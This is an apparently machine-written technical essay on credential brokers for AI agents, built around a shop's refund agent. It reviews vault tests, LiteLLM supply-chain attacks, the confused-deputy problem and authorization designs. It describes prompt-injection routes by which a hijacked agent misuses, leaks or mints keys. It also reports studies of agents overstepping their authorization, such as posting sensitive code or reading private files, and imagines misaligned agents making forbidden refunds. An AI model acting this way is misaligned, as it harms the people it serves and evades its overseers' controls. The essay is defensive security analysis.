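A placeholder easily meets the PCI Security Standards Council's requirement that a stand-in reveal nothing about the original. The string `proxy-managed` is the same for every user, so a key cannot be computed from it. It is also easier to recognise as a stand-in than a 16-digit payment token that looks like a card number, although a placeholder made to pass a format check loses that advantage.

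The comparison is weaker at the other end of the transaction. The company that runs a payment vault can process the refund itself, but a broker has to send the real key to the payment company every time. The agent then receives whatever the payment company sends back.

A placeholder can also be worth stealing, like a payment token that a thief can spend. terok's broker accepts the placeholder as proof of which task is asking, so anyone who has the placeholder and can reach the broker can use the key behind it. The broker listens on an address that other machines can't reach, which makes a stolen placeholder useless to most outsiders but not to another program on the same machine. Hartman's use of DPoP addresses this risk for access tokens, much as a cryptogram does for network tokens.

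Credential brokering differs from payment tokenization most in who can redeem the stand-in. A shop's marketing database can fall out of assessment scope partly because it can't redeem its payment tokens. An agent, however, needs to be able to redeem its placeholders through the broker to do tasks such as refunding a kettle.

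## Where a brokered secret can still leak

Operators rely on a credential broker to guarantee that code the agent controls can't read a credential and that the credential goes only to its intended destination. For the kettle refund, this means the shop's API key never appears in the sandbox and only the payment company receives it. Both guarantees still hold if a thief persuades the agent to request an undeserved refund.

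Two examinations in 2026 found no way for an agent to read a credential from a broker's vault. Neither looked closely at what services send back to the agent or at attacks on the broker itself, and those are probably the larger risks.

### Corvic's tests of its own vault

Kenney and colleagues tested the vault that their employer, Corvic, sells. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in the sandbox where Corvic runs agents' Python code. Each experiment could use one connector, Corvic's term for a stored credential and the address of the service that accepts it. One experiment had a connector for GitHub, and the other had one for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

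The evaluation used 16 probes in seven areas, with the expected result of each fixed in advance. Five probes checked whether the vault attached the key only to requests for the right host. Environment variables, files, the calling program's view of its own request, unrelated services and cloud logins had two probes each. The last probe checked that an authorised call worked.

None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a credential, and none of the 12 usual credential file locations existed. The sandbox's code prepared a request to GitHub without an Authorization header, so the vault must have added the header later. Attempts to get credentials from the addresses that Amazon's and Google's clouds reserve for their own machines timed out after six seconds.

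A sandbox with no network connection would also have passed most of these probes, so the team needed controls. As a positive control, the code called GitHub without supplying a credential, and GitHub accepted the call and identified the account. As negative controls, the same code called OpenAI's API and three echo services, which are websites that send back whatever request they receive. OpenAI rejected the call because it carried no credential, and the echo services returned no credential.

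All 16 probes produced the expected security result, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED takes its key in the web address, but the connector was configured to send it in the Authorization header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure because the key wasn't exposed to anyone who shouldn't have it.

The failure weakens the first experiment because a vault that never attached the FRED key to anything would have passed the same negative controls. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the GitHub connector. The team also searched for strings in common key formats, which could miss a key in an unusual format. Planting a dummy key and searching for its exact value would have been a stronger test.

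#### Threat scores

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is a likelihood from 1 to 5 multiplied by an impact from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Key found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
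| Reuse of a long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These are expert judgements by people who work for the vendor, and the experiments don't measure them. The order is plausible. A vault does little about excessive permissions because a key that can delete data can still do so when a broker attaches it. The drop for prompt injection is harder to assess, since none of the probes had a model read a malicious message. Kenney and colleagues say running an established prompt-injection benchmark against the vault would be the most valuable next step.

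#### What Corvic didn't test

The probes didn't cover redirects, in which a service sends the caller to another address, or tricks that make a trusted hostname lead to a different machine. They also didn't cover the renewal of expired access tokens, tools that control a browser, or a permitted service that an attacker has taken over. There were no repeated trials and no tests under heavy load.

Kenney and colleagues didn't verify how the vault encrypts its contents, separates customers from one another, limits what administrators can do or logs activity. Several of these unchecked areas matter more than what the team tested. A company that sells a vault is unlikely to leave keys in an environment variable, but it could easily mishandle a redirect.

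### Pluto Security's examination of Managed Agents

Pluto Security (2026), a security company, examined Anthropic's Managed Agents in April, when the service was in public beta. It created test agents, allowed one sandbox to connect only to GitHub's API, and had the agent inside run commands to map its environment.

Pluto reports that credentials in Anthropic's vault never enter the sandbox and that the agent can't even list the vault's contents, and it calls this the platform's strongest security property. Pluto is independent of Anthropic, while Kenney and colleagues were not independent of Corvic. But Pluto describes its network tests in much more detail than any search for a vault credential, and it supports its claim partly by quoting Anthropic. Corvic's GitHub experiment is more direct evidence on this point.

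In its network tests, Pluto removed the sandbox's proxy settings, tried to connect directly to public addresses, and tried to use one container's proxy login from another. Every attempt failed. This helps contain secrets that do reach the sandbox, because the agent has to send them through a proxy that can block the request.

The agent could still read its environment variables, any files the operator had loaded, and the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. One variable held the sandbox's login for the network proxy, which included a readable list of permitted hosts. The list contained the one host Pluto had allowed and six that Anthropic had chosen. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use the list to see where it could send data.

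The default settings made such exposure more dangerous. A new agent could use all eight built-in tools without asking anyone and connect to the whole internet. If the shop had put its API key in a settings file, an email with injected instructions could have led the agent to read the key and send it to a stranger. Anthropic did require a person's approval by default for external MCP tools.

#### Changes since April

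In April the vault supplied credentials only for MCP connections, so a developer whose program expected an API key in an environment variable had an obvious reason to put the real key there. Anthropic later added placeholders that remove that reason, but the operator still has to set one up for each key.

*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an April review by the engineer hi120ki, repeats Anthropic's original explanation that the service embeds the repository's access token in the local Git settings, but concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. These statements contradict each other if the settings contain the token in plain text. Anthropic later explained that a proxy adds the token, which also removes this doubt.

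#### How far to trust the boundary

Pluto Security's tests show only that the attempts it made in April failed. A more capable attacker might break out of the sandbox or into the proxy using a method Pluto didn't try. Pluto's separate guide for operators therefore goes too far when it says the vault prevents credential theft through prompt injection "regardless of how sophisticated the attack".

An attacker may not need to break the boundary at all, because the broker itself passes information back into the sandbox with every reply.

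### When a service sends the key back

The broker controls the request but not the payment company's reply. If that reply repeats the key, the broker may pass the key on to the agent.

The echo services in Corvic's experiments send back everything they receive, and they revealed nothing only because the vault never sent them the key. Suppose the payment company has a diagnostic page that does the same, or an error message that prints the failed request with its headers. The company is on the key's list of permitted hosts, so the broker attaches the key to the request, and the company sends it back in the response. The agent can then read the key even though the destination check worked correctly.

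varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a broker that runs on a developer's own computer, is unusually frank about this. varlock controls which hosts receive a secret, but it can't stop those hosts from returning it. As a second line of defence, it scrubs replies, which means it searches them for the real key and puts the placeholder back.

varlock scrubs keys only from uncompressed text replies of up to two megabytes, and lets all other replies through unchecked. It also looks only for exact copies of a key, so it misses one written in any other way, such as in a different encoding or with its ending cut off. Anyone who knows how the key was changed can often recover it.

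Part of a key can be almost as useful as the whole. Suppose an error message prints all but the last two characters of the shop's key. If each missing character is a letter or a digit, there are 62 × 62 = 3,844 possibilities, far fewer than the 100,000 that remain for a typical truncated card number. A payment company that limits failed logins would slow these guesses, but the shop shouldn't have to depend on that.

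varlock notes that real services rarely repeat credentials, and this is probably right for ordinary successful replies. Errors and diagnostic pages are the likelier source, and a hijacked agent can provoke errors on purpose. varlock's advice is to attach a secret only for hosts the operator trusts not to return it.

A better remedy, where practical, is for the broker to limit what it returns to the agent. For the kettle, the agent needs to know only whether the refund succeeded, the amount and perhaps a reference number. A broker that passed on only those fields would drop an unexpected copy of the headers without having to recognise the key. Someone has to write a rule for each service, which is reasonable for a refund agent that uses one payment company but much less so for a coding agent that calls dozens of services.

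#### Replies that point elsewhere

Redirects can break the second guarantee. If a permitted host redirects a request and the broker follows the redirect itself, the broker has to check the new destination before sending the key again. If the broker passes the redirect back to the agent instead, the agent's next request goes through the normal check.

A loose list of allowed hosts can cause the same kind of leak without a redirect. Some companies let their customers create sites under a shared domain, so an operator who permits every subdomain there also permits sites that belong to strangers. Listing exact hostnames avoids this and takes little effort for a service like the payment company, whose address rarely changes.

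### When a permitted request creates a new key

Scrubbing can find only the secrets the broker already knows. Many services let an authorised caller create more keys, and they return each new key in the reply because the caller has no other way to learn it.

Suppose the payment company issues new keys on request, and the shop's key has permission to make that request. A hijacked agent asks for a new key. Because the request is going to the right host, the broker attaches the shop's key and passes back the reply. The agent now has a working key that was never in the vault.

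Both guarantees still hold for the original key, which the agent has never seen and which went only to the payment company. But the attacker has gained almost everything they would have gained by stealing that key. They can use the new key from anywhere without going through the broker, and it may keep working after the shop replaces the original.

Some replies contain bearer credentials that don't look like keys. For example, a cloud storage service may return a signed link, a web address that lets anyone who has it download a file until the link expires. Kenney and colleagues advise operators to remove signed links from logs, along with passwords and headers.

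Renewing an OAuth login can also leak a secret in everyday use. If the agent's own software requests the renewal, the service sends the new access token into the sandbox, so the broker should handle renewals itself. According to hi120ki, Anthropic does this for MCP connections once the operator has stored the renewal details in the vault.

The most reliable defence against new keys is to use a credential that can't create any. If the payment company can issue a key that only makes refunds, a request for another key will fail whatever the broker does. If the company can't, the broker can restrict the agent to the refund address. varlock's rules can match the path and the type of request as well as the host, so an operator could permit only refunds.

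Listing permitted requests is safer than listing forbidden ones. A list of forbidden requests works only if the operator knows every call that might return a credential, and it goes out of date when the service adds another such call.

### Secrets outside the broker's reach

A broker doesn't protect copies of a key that already exist elsewhere. When the shop moves its key into the vault, the old settings file, the developer's chat and the agent's saved notes still contain it. Deleting every copy is difficult, so the shop should get a new key from the payment company, put it straight into the vault and cancel the old one, which makes any forgotten copies useless.

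Tools that run in the operator's own application need separate care because, as Pluto points out, the sandbox, the network limits and the vault don't protect them. A "refund order" tool can keep the key away from the agent, but the application holds the key and returns the result to the model. If the tool passes on a raw error message, it can leak the key as easily as any other service could.

#### Brokers on a developer's computer

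A broker gives weaker protection when it shares a computer and a user account with the agent. According to varlock, a determined agent in this position can start a program outside the broker's view and get the secrets from wherever the broker gets them. The placeholder still prevents accidental leaks, such as a key in a test file or debugging message. It won't reliably stop an agent that is looking for the key, so varlock recommends adding a sandbox.

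The agent may also be able to edit the broker's rules, since these often sit in the project it is working on. If it could add a host to the list of allowed hosts and reload the rules, the broker would send the key to that host. varlock refuses a reload from the agent, but it recognises the agent by markers that the agent could remove. Operators should therefore keep the rules where the agent can't write to them.

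#### The broker's own logs

The broker must handle the real key in readable form, so its logs are a likely place for a leak. LiteLLM, a gateway that holds companies' keys for AI providers, reported such a bug on 18 March (LiteLLM, 2026). Customers can add their own filters to check requests, and some filters returned the whole request when they finished. LiteLLM then logged the result, including Authorization headers in plain text. Administrators could see the headers in the spending records, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system could see them there.

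No attacker was necessary, and requests continued to work normally. LiteLLM gives the duration of the problem as unknown.

### Attacks on LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers also published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and October and tried to exploit a flaw in its key check in April. These incidents are the best available evidence of what happens when attackers target a program that holds many companies' keys.

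#### The March attack

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent stole a powerful access token from Trivy's project in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access survived. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish malicious versions of Trivy.

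LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the latest version of the Trivy scanner. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that every build step shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing new versions. Trivy did not need these credentials but could read them.

On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the malware looked for, including environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and server login keys. The malware in the second version ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

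FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. An MCP plugin in one of its coding tools had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, without anyone choosing it. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

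LiteLLM says people could download the malicious versions for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable, because it carried out the quarantine and counts the downloads. Many of the downloads will have been automated, and one machine can account for several.

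#### Checking Hartman's figures

Hartman gives two figures for the wider campaign, 300 gigabytes and 500,000 corporate identities. The second appears to be a misunderstanding. A BleepingComputer report, reposted by Fixed Intel, says the malware sent out data roughly 500,000 times. Many of these transmissions were duplicates, and BleepingComputer could not confirm the number.

The Hacker News (2026) later reported that the security firm CloudSEK obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 stolen files and linked it to more than 2,500 organisations. It stresses that this is not a count of victims, because a stolen file doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes a 153-gigabyte archive with almost the same number of files. That is about half of Hartman's total size, so the attackers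 may have taken more than this archive contains.

The Hacker News reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected Mercor, and that the EU's cybersecurity service traced the theft of about 92 gigabytes of data from a European Commission cloud account to the Trivy attack.

SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 95% of them already appeared in the stolen data before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Most of the exposure therefore came from elsewhere, and the timing points to Trivy. The secrets were the kind usually found on build machines. Private keys turned up for 481 organisations and AWS keys for 321, compared with 157 for OpenAI keys.

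The March attack is a better argument for keeping credentials away from programs that don't need them than against keeping many long-lived credentials in one process, which is the lesson Hartman draws. LiteLLM says that the attack didn't affect its official container image or its cloud service, where companies' provider keys would be most concentrated. The malware mostly gathered scattered secrets from developers' computers and build servers, as the s1ngularity malware had done. A broker would have helped keep those secrets away from programs that didn't need them.

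#### The April flaw

In April LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in the code its gateway uses to check callers' keys. An attacker could read the gateway's database without a valid key. The *LiteLLM* entry in OSV, a public catalogue of software flaws, warns of unauthorised access to the credentials the gateway manages.

SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the first attacks came 36 hours after GitHub's public database listed the flaw, so operators had little time to install the fix. The attackers went directly to the tables that hold API keys, provider credentials and the gateway's settings, so they clearly knew where LiteLLM keeps its most valuable data. Sysdig, the firm that observed the attacks, did not consider this a confirmed compromise.

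#### The October attack

The October attack fits Hartman's warning much better. In May, someone at LiteLLM had published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the company noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

On 21 October LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to three GitHub access tokens that an attacker stole. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials both to submit malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

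*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this version also took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database. This time the official container images were affected too, and anyone who installed the one labelled "latest" that afternoon could have received the malware. Martin cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of publication, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could access.

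In the March attack, someone uploaded LiteLLM packages without going through the release system. LiteLLM then separated its build steps, started signing its container images, and adopted short-lived credentials for publishing on PyPI, which would have made that attack harder to repeat. In October the attacker used the release system itself, so users received a malicious version with LiteLLM's genuine signature.

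Short-lived credentials would have given LiteLLM's users some protection. An AWS credential that expired after a few minutes would have been useless by the time the attacker tried it, unless the malware was still on the machine and could collect new ones.

### One store or many copies

When an operator moves every key into one broker, anyone who gains full access to it, for example with LiteLLM's master key, can use them all.

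The workspace API key in Managed Agents is a key of this kind. hi120ki quotes Anthropic's warning that anyone with API access to a workspace, the account area that a team shares, can use the credentials in its vaults. In hi120ki's example, Bob starts a session with Alice's vault and can then read and change her notes in Notion, a document service. Bob never sees Alice's credential, so it technically stays secret. The operator can prevent this misuse by giving users a separate interface that lets them register only their own credentials, and by guarding the workspace's API key as strictly as the most powerful credential in the vault.

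A rough calculation helps to compare one store with many copies. Suppose each key has *c* copies in separate systems, and each copy has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that the key leaks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*c*

If a key has eight copies, each with an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is about 7.7%. If a broker holds the only copy, the chance of a leak is *q*, the probability that someone breaks into the broker. The broker is safer for that key whenever *q* is below 7.7%.

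Under these assumptions, a shop with 50 keys would lose an average of about four a year from scattered copies, and 1.5 a year from a broker with a 3% annual chance of a break-in. But a break-in at the broker would expose all 50 keys at once, so the shop would lose none in most years and all of them in a bad year.

The independence assumption makes scattered copies look safer than they are. The March malware took everything it could read on each machine, so eight copies on one computer could be stolen together, and a machine with 50 keys in its settings files could also lose all 50 at once. Many companies already keep many secrets in one place, as a broker does, but without a broker's controls.

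The operator can also make a break-in less damaging. Keeping secrets for different purposes in separate vaults means that the theft of the refund agent's key doesn't expose the company's cloud accounts. Hartman recommends adding canary credentials, which are fake entries that no legitimate program would use, so that any attempt to use one raises an alarm. Because every legitimate request comes from the broker, the shop can also ask the payment company to accept the key only from the broker's network address, if the company supports this. A thief who copied the key would then have to send requests through the broker's network.

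A central store speeds up recovery too. After the March attack, affected companies had to work out which secrets each machine could have read and replace them one by one. A company with a broker would know which keys the broker held and could replace them all in one place. It would still have to replace them promptly. LiteLLM knew in May that its master key had been public, but the key still worked in October.

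For most operators, a single store seems the better choice, provided they can defend it well. A company with a security team can run its own broker, install fixes within a day or two and watch for unusual requests. A small shop probably can't, and would do better with a broker run by an established provider, even though it would then depend on the provider's security and share the service with other customers. Hartman's version for small teams combines the component that delivers credentials with access to the vault, so a single break-in could expose every key. A shop that runs this version should store only the keys its agents need and give each one the narrowest permissions the service offers.

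## Misuse of a secret that the agent cannot read

The case for credential brokering can sound like a proof:

1. An agent can do harm with the shop's API key only if it has the key.
2. An agent behind a broker doesn't have the key.
3. Therefore an agent behind a broker can't do harm with the key.

The second premise mostly holds, apart from old copies of the key and leaks through replies. The first premise is false. An agent without the key can still misuse it through a broker, which holds the key and uses it on request. If the first premise were true, the agent couldn't do its job either, because it sends deserved and undeserved refunds to the payment company in the same way.

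A good credential broker prevents harm that requires a copy of the key, such as selling it or using it from another continent. The remaining risk is whatever the agent can do by asking the broker to use the key on its behalf.

### The confused deputy

This problem is much older than AI agents. Its name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output.

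Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the compiler, so it let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

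The user had no permission to change that file and never stole a password. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using for a particular file. Adding more checks on file names didn't help much, and when Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The refund agent is in much the same position. Suppose an injected instruction in an email tells it to refund an order for an undamaged kettle. The broker attaches the shop's key as usual, and the payment company accepts it. Both have worked correctly, but neither checks whether the customer was owed a refund.

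Agents are also harder to protect than Hardy's compiler because a model receives everything as one stream of text, whereas the compiler received the user's file name in a known place. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's decisions are probabilistic, unlike a compiler's.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the confused deputy into symbols. Let *R* be the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. A user *u* exploits an agent *a* to reach a resource *x* when:

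(*u*, *x*) ∉ *R* and (*a*, *x*) ∈ *R*

For example, an employee who can't open the salary database asks an agent that can. The definition is harder to apply to refunds. No customer may use the payment company's refund service directly, so if *x* is that service, even a deserved refund counts as an attack. *R* has to contain more specific facts, such as that Priya Nair may receive a refund on order 58213. The payment company doesn't have those facts, so the shop must supply them.

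Hardy's own remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not have supplied one for them. Similarly, when a customer logs in, a shop's software can give the agent a permit for only that customer's orders. A request to refund someone else's order would then fail, even if an email had persuaded the agent to make it.

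### What a broker denies an agent

An agent can use a secret without having it. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that need secrets, aims to let an agent trigger the operations its user authorised without ever gaining authority that it can reuse. An ordinary broker achieves only part of this, because it keeps the key from the agent but lets the agent go on using it for as long as the broker accepts its requests.

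*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents in which the credential proxy also limits how often an agent can make requests, where it can send them and how large they can be.

| What the agent might do | Does a broker prevent it? | A compromised refund agent | A misaligned refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the key | Yes, apart from leaks through replies | The attacker has no key to sell | The agent can't save the key in its notes |
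| Use the key from another machine | Yes | The attacker has to work through the shop's agent | The agent can't make calls that are missing from the broker's log |
| Use the key after the session | Yes, if the broker ends the agent's access | The attacker has to hijack the agent again | A new session has only the access the shop gives it |
| Take a harmful but permitted action | No | Refunds for an accomplice | Refunds that the shop's policy forbids |
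| Read data the key gives access to | No | Customers' payment records | Records the task doesn't require |
| Pass that data on | Only to blocked destinations | An email to the attacker | An email to someone who shouldn't have the data |

Brokering restricts a compromised agent more than a misaligned one. An outside attacker usually wants to copy the key and use it whenever they like. A misaligned agent can already have the broker use the key on its behalf, so one that grants forbidden refunds to please customers would gain nothing from reading it. A copy would be very useful, however, to an agent that wants to act unobserved or after its session has ended.

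Blocking unknown destinations doesn't fully solve the last problem in the table, because an attacker can have stolen data sent to their own account on an approved service, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* (2025).

#### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents exceed their instructions fairly often even when nobody attacks them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 286 tasks to four models in three harnesses. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the tests measured what agents do when only their instructions restrain them. The agents did something the user hadn't authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference to this rate.

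In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent found the right fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. In another task, an agent looking for a sales target listed the computer's environment variables and read a private finance file outside its workspace. A broker would have kept real keys out of those variables, but it would not have stopped the agents from posting the code or reading the finance file.

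Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks in which an injected instruction in one task and an ordinary pressure in the other pushed the agent towards the same kind of forbidden action. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure. Filtering out malicious text would therefore leave much of the problem in place.

Agents probably overstep less often in everyday use than the overall rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues developed the tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had gone too far, so every task contains a temptation. Many of the failures also look more like carelessness than the pursuit of some other goal, though a careless refund costs the shop as much as a deliberate one.

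### Narrower and shorter-lived permissions

The usual first response is to narrow the key's permissions. A refund-only key can't create new keys or read customers' payment records. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a system that gives an agent a separate permit for each call. In one small scenario, the ordinary set-up granted all eight permissions, while their system issued four and still allowed every legitimate action.

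But the refund agent must be able to make refunds, and that is its most dangerous permission. Removing its other permissions protects the shop's customers and other systems, but it doesn't make undeserved refunds less likely.

Permissions that closely fit one task may also be wrong for the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested this with Progent, a system in which a model writes rules about which tool calls to allow. Agents completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the rules written for the first request stayed in force, and in 41 when the model wrote new rules for each request. A refund agent that answers hundreds of emails would need new rules for each one, based on a request from a customer who may be the attacker.

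Short lifetimes make forgotten copies of a credential expire quickly, but a hijacked agent can act immediately. Hartman warns that an attacker can do significant damage even with a short-lived credential. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao argue more generally that limits on time or the number of calls can't distinguish legitimate calls from an attacker's calls made within the same limits. In one of their scenarios, a system with only those two limits allowed eight calls before its allowance ran out, while AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls.

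Sender-constrained credentials don't help either, because a hijacked or misaligned agent can sign its own requests.

### Checking the values in each call

A more direct response is to check what the agent is asking for. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes deciding which tools an agent may use from deciding whether it may make a particular call with particular values. A shop that gives its agent a refund tool has made the first decision, but if it accepts any amount and destination the model supplies, it has left the second to the model.

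Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. Each lets the developer restrict which tools are available, but none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are authorised. Some check the format, but a correctly formatted account number can still belong to a thief. The audit doesn't cover any checks that Stripe makes on its own servers.

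Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap with a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The request stood in for a hijacked model's output. LangChain made the change on a simulated payment system. ScopeGate, a checking program, rejected the identical request because the new account wasn't on the operator's list.

Before allowing a refund, ScopeGate checks that:

- the refund tool is on the operator's list;
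- restricted values, such as the destination account, are among those the operator allows;
- the amount is a finite number between zero and the operator's ceiling;
- the request has an identifier that prevents a repeat from causing a second refund.

It refuses the call if any check fails or produces an error. Like a broker's own rules, these limits have to stay where the agent can't change them.

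An early version of ScopeGate failed because its amount check lacked this wording. Computers have a value called NaN, "not a number", and any comparison with it is false. A program that rejects amounts greater than $50 therefore lets NaN through. Requiring a finite number in the permitted range blocks NaN.

The corrected version blocked all 48 of Mellafe Zuvic's prepared attempts to bypass it, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It allowed ten legitimate calls. The tests are small and their author also wrote the program, but the code is public, so others can repeat the tests.

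These checks apply equally to compromised and misaligned agents because they don't depend on why the agent made the call. For the same reason, they can't stop a call that follows the rules but is based on a false claim. A $40 refund to the original card passes every check even if the kettle is in perfect condition.

#### Where a value came from

AgentCap also tracks where the model could have found each sensitive value. If a payment's recipient appears only in text that the operator has marked as untrusted, the system refuses the payment. It accepts the recipient if the name also appears in the user's instructions.

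This is a good defence against an injected account number, but it is hard to apply to the refund agent, because an honest customer's order number also arrives in an email that the shop has no reason to trust. The shop would have to confirm the number from a more trustworthy source, such as the customer's login. The check does little against a misaligned agent, which can choose a real customer, a real order and the correct price, all from the shop's own records.

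#### Combinations of permitted actions

Calls that are harmless separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that may read confidential records and send email can leak the records. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's actions during a session and blocks forbidden combinations. It can also block longer sequences, such as reading a record, copying it to a file and then sending the file.

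The system protects only against the combinations on its list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list used against a standard set of attacks, the share of successful data thefts rose from zero to 39.9%. The system also starts each session with an empty history, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading a record in one session and sending it in the next.

The refund agent has to read the customer's order and write to the customer, so a blanket ban on combining the two would stop its work. The shop needs a more specific rule, for example that the agent may send an order's details only to the email address stored with that order.

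### Delegation that can only remove authority

Agents often give part of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives an example of how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

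The remedy is a rule that delegation can never add authority. If *A* is the set of actions an agent may take, then at every step:

*A*_child ⊆ *A*_parent

In Muruaga's version, the sub-agent gets only the permissions that its parent has and its own role includes. The finance agent's role includes payments, but the summarising agent had permission only to read, so the system refuses the invoice payment. The same rule applies at each further step, so no sub-agent can gain a permission that the first agent lacked.

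Software outside the model has to calculate the overlap. If the parent agent chose its sub-agent's permissions without a check, an injected instruction could lead it to grant overly broad ones.

For limits on quantity, Muruaga requires each sub-agent to start with its parent's usage already counted. If the refund agent may make 20 refunds and has made 15, a sub-agent can make at most five. Otherwise the agent could get a fresh allowance by delegating. But this rule applies to each chain of delegation separately, so it doesn't limit the combined total of sub-agents working in parallel. If the agent creates four sub-agents after its fifteenth refund, each can make five, for 20 more in total. The broker should therefore count all refunds made with the shop's key in one place.

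Narrowing works well when a sub-agent has a small, safe job. Suppose the refund agent gives a German complaint to a sub-agent that may only translate text. If an instruction injected into the complaint hijacks the translator, the attacker still can't make a refund directly. But the translator can return a false translation in which the customer reports a much more expensive broken kettle, and the refund agent may believe it and make the refund with its own authority. Narrowing limits what each agent may do, but it doesn't stop one agent from misleading another.

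It also allows *A*_child to equal *A*_parent, so a careless operator can satisfy it without narrowing anything. Another gap, which Hartman points out, is that an attacker who takes over several agents can combine permissions that are harmless separately.

### How much a hijacked agent can refund

Since some misuse will get past every check, the shop should also limit how much money it can lose. Suppose the broker rejects any refund above $50 and allows no more than 20 an hour. If *m* is the maximum refund, *n* the number allowed per hour and *t* the number of hours before someone stops the agent, the loss *L* satisfies:

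*L* ≤ *m* × *n* × *t*

If the shop notices after two hours, it loses at most $50 × 20 × 2 = $2,000. This limit holds whatever the attacker or the model does, as long as every refund goes through the broker. The actual loss would probably be lower, because legitimate refunds use up part of the allowance.

The $2,000 limit is correct if the broker allows at most 20 refunds in any 60-minute period. If the broker instead resets the count on the hour, an attack from 12:30 to 14:30 can use the allowances for the hours starting at 12:00, 13:00 and 14:00, for a total of 60 refunds and a loss of $3,000.

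The two-hour figure also assumes that the shop's staff will notice an attack within that time, which the broker can't enforce. If an attack starts at six in the evening and nobody looks at the refunds until nine the next morning, the hourly limit allows up to $15,000 in refunds. A daily limit would help more here than a lower hourly one, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the attack.

A misaligned agent might stay well below these limits. Three undeserved $40 refunds a day would look normal on any hourly chart, yet they would cost the shop $43,800 in a year. The shop could detect the pattern only by comparing the refunds with other evidence, such as how many customers returned a broken kettle.

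The calculation covers refunds and nothing else. It leaves out:

- customer records the agent reads or sends to someone else, which the shop can't recover as it might recover money;
- honest customers whose refunds fail because an attacker has used up the hour's allowance;
- other actions the key permits, such as cancelling subscriptions;
- refunds through other agents or keys with separate allowances.

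The first is often the most serious. The shop could limit how many records the agent reads per hour, but it would be hard to judge what each record is worth. The best protection is to give the agent only the fields it needs for the order it is handling.

### Dantuluri and Sundi's broker

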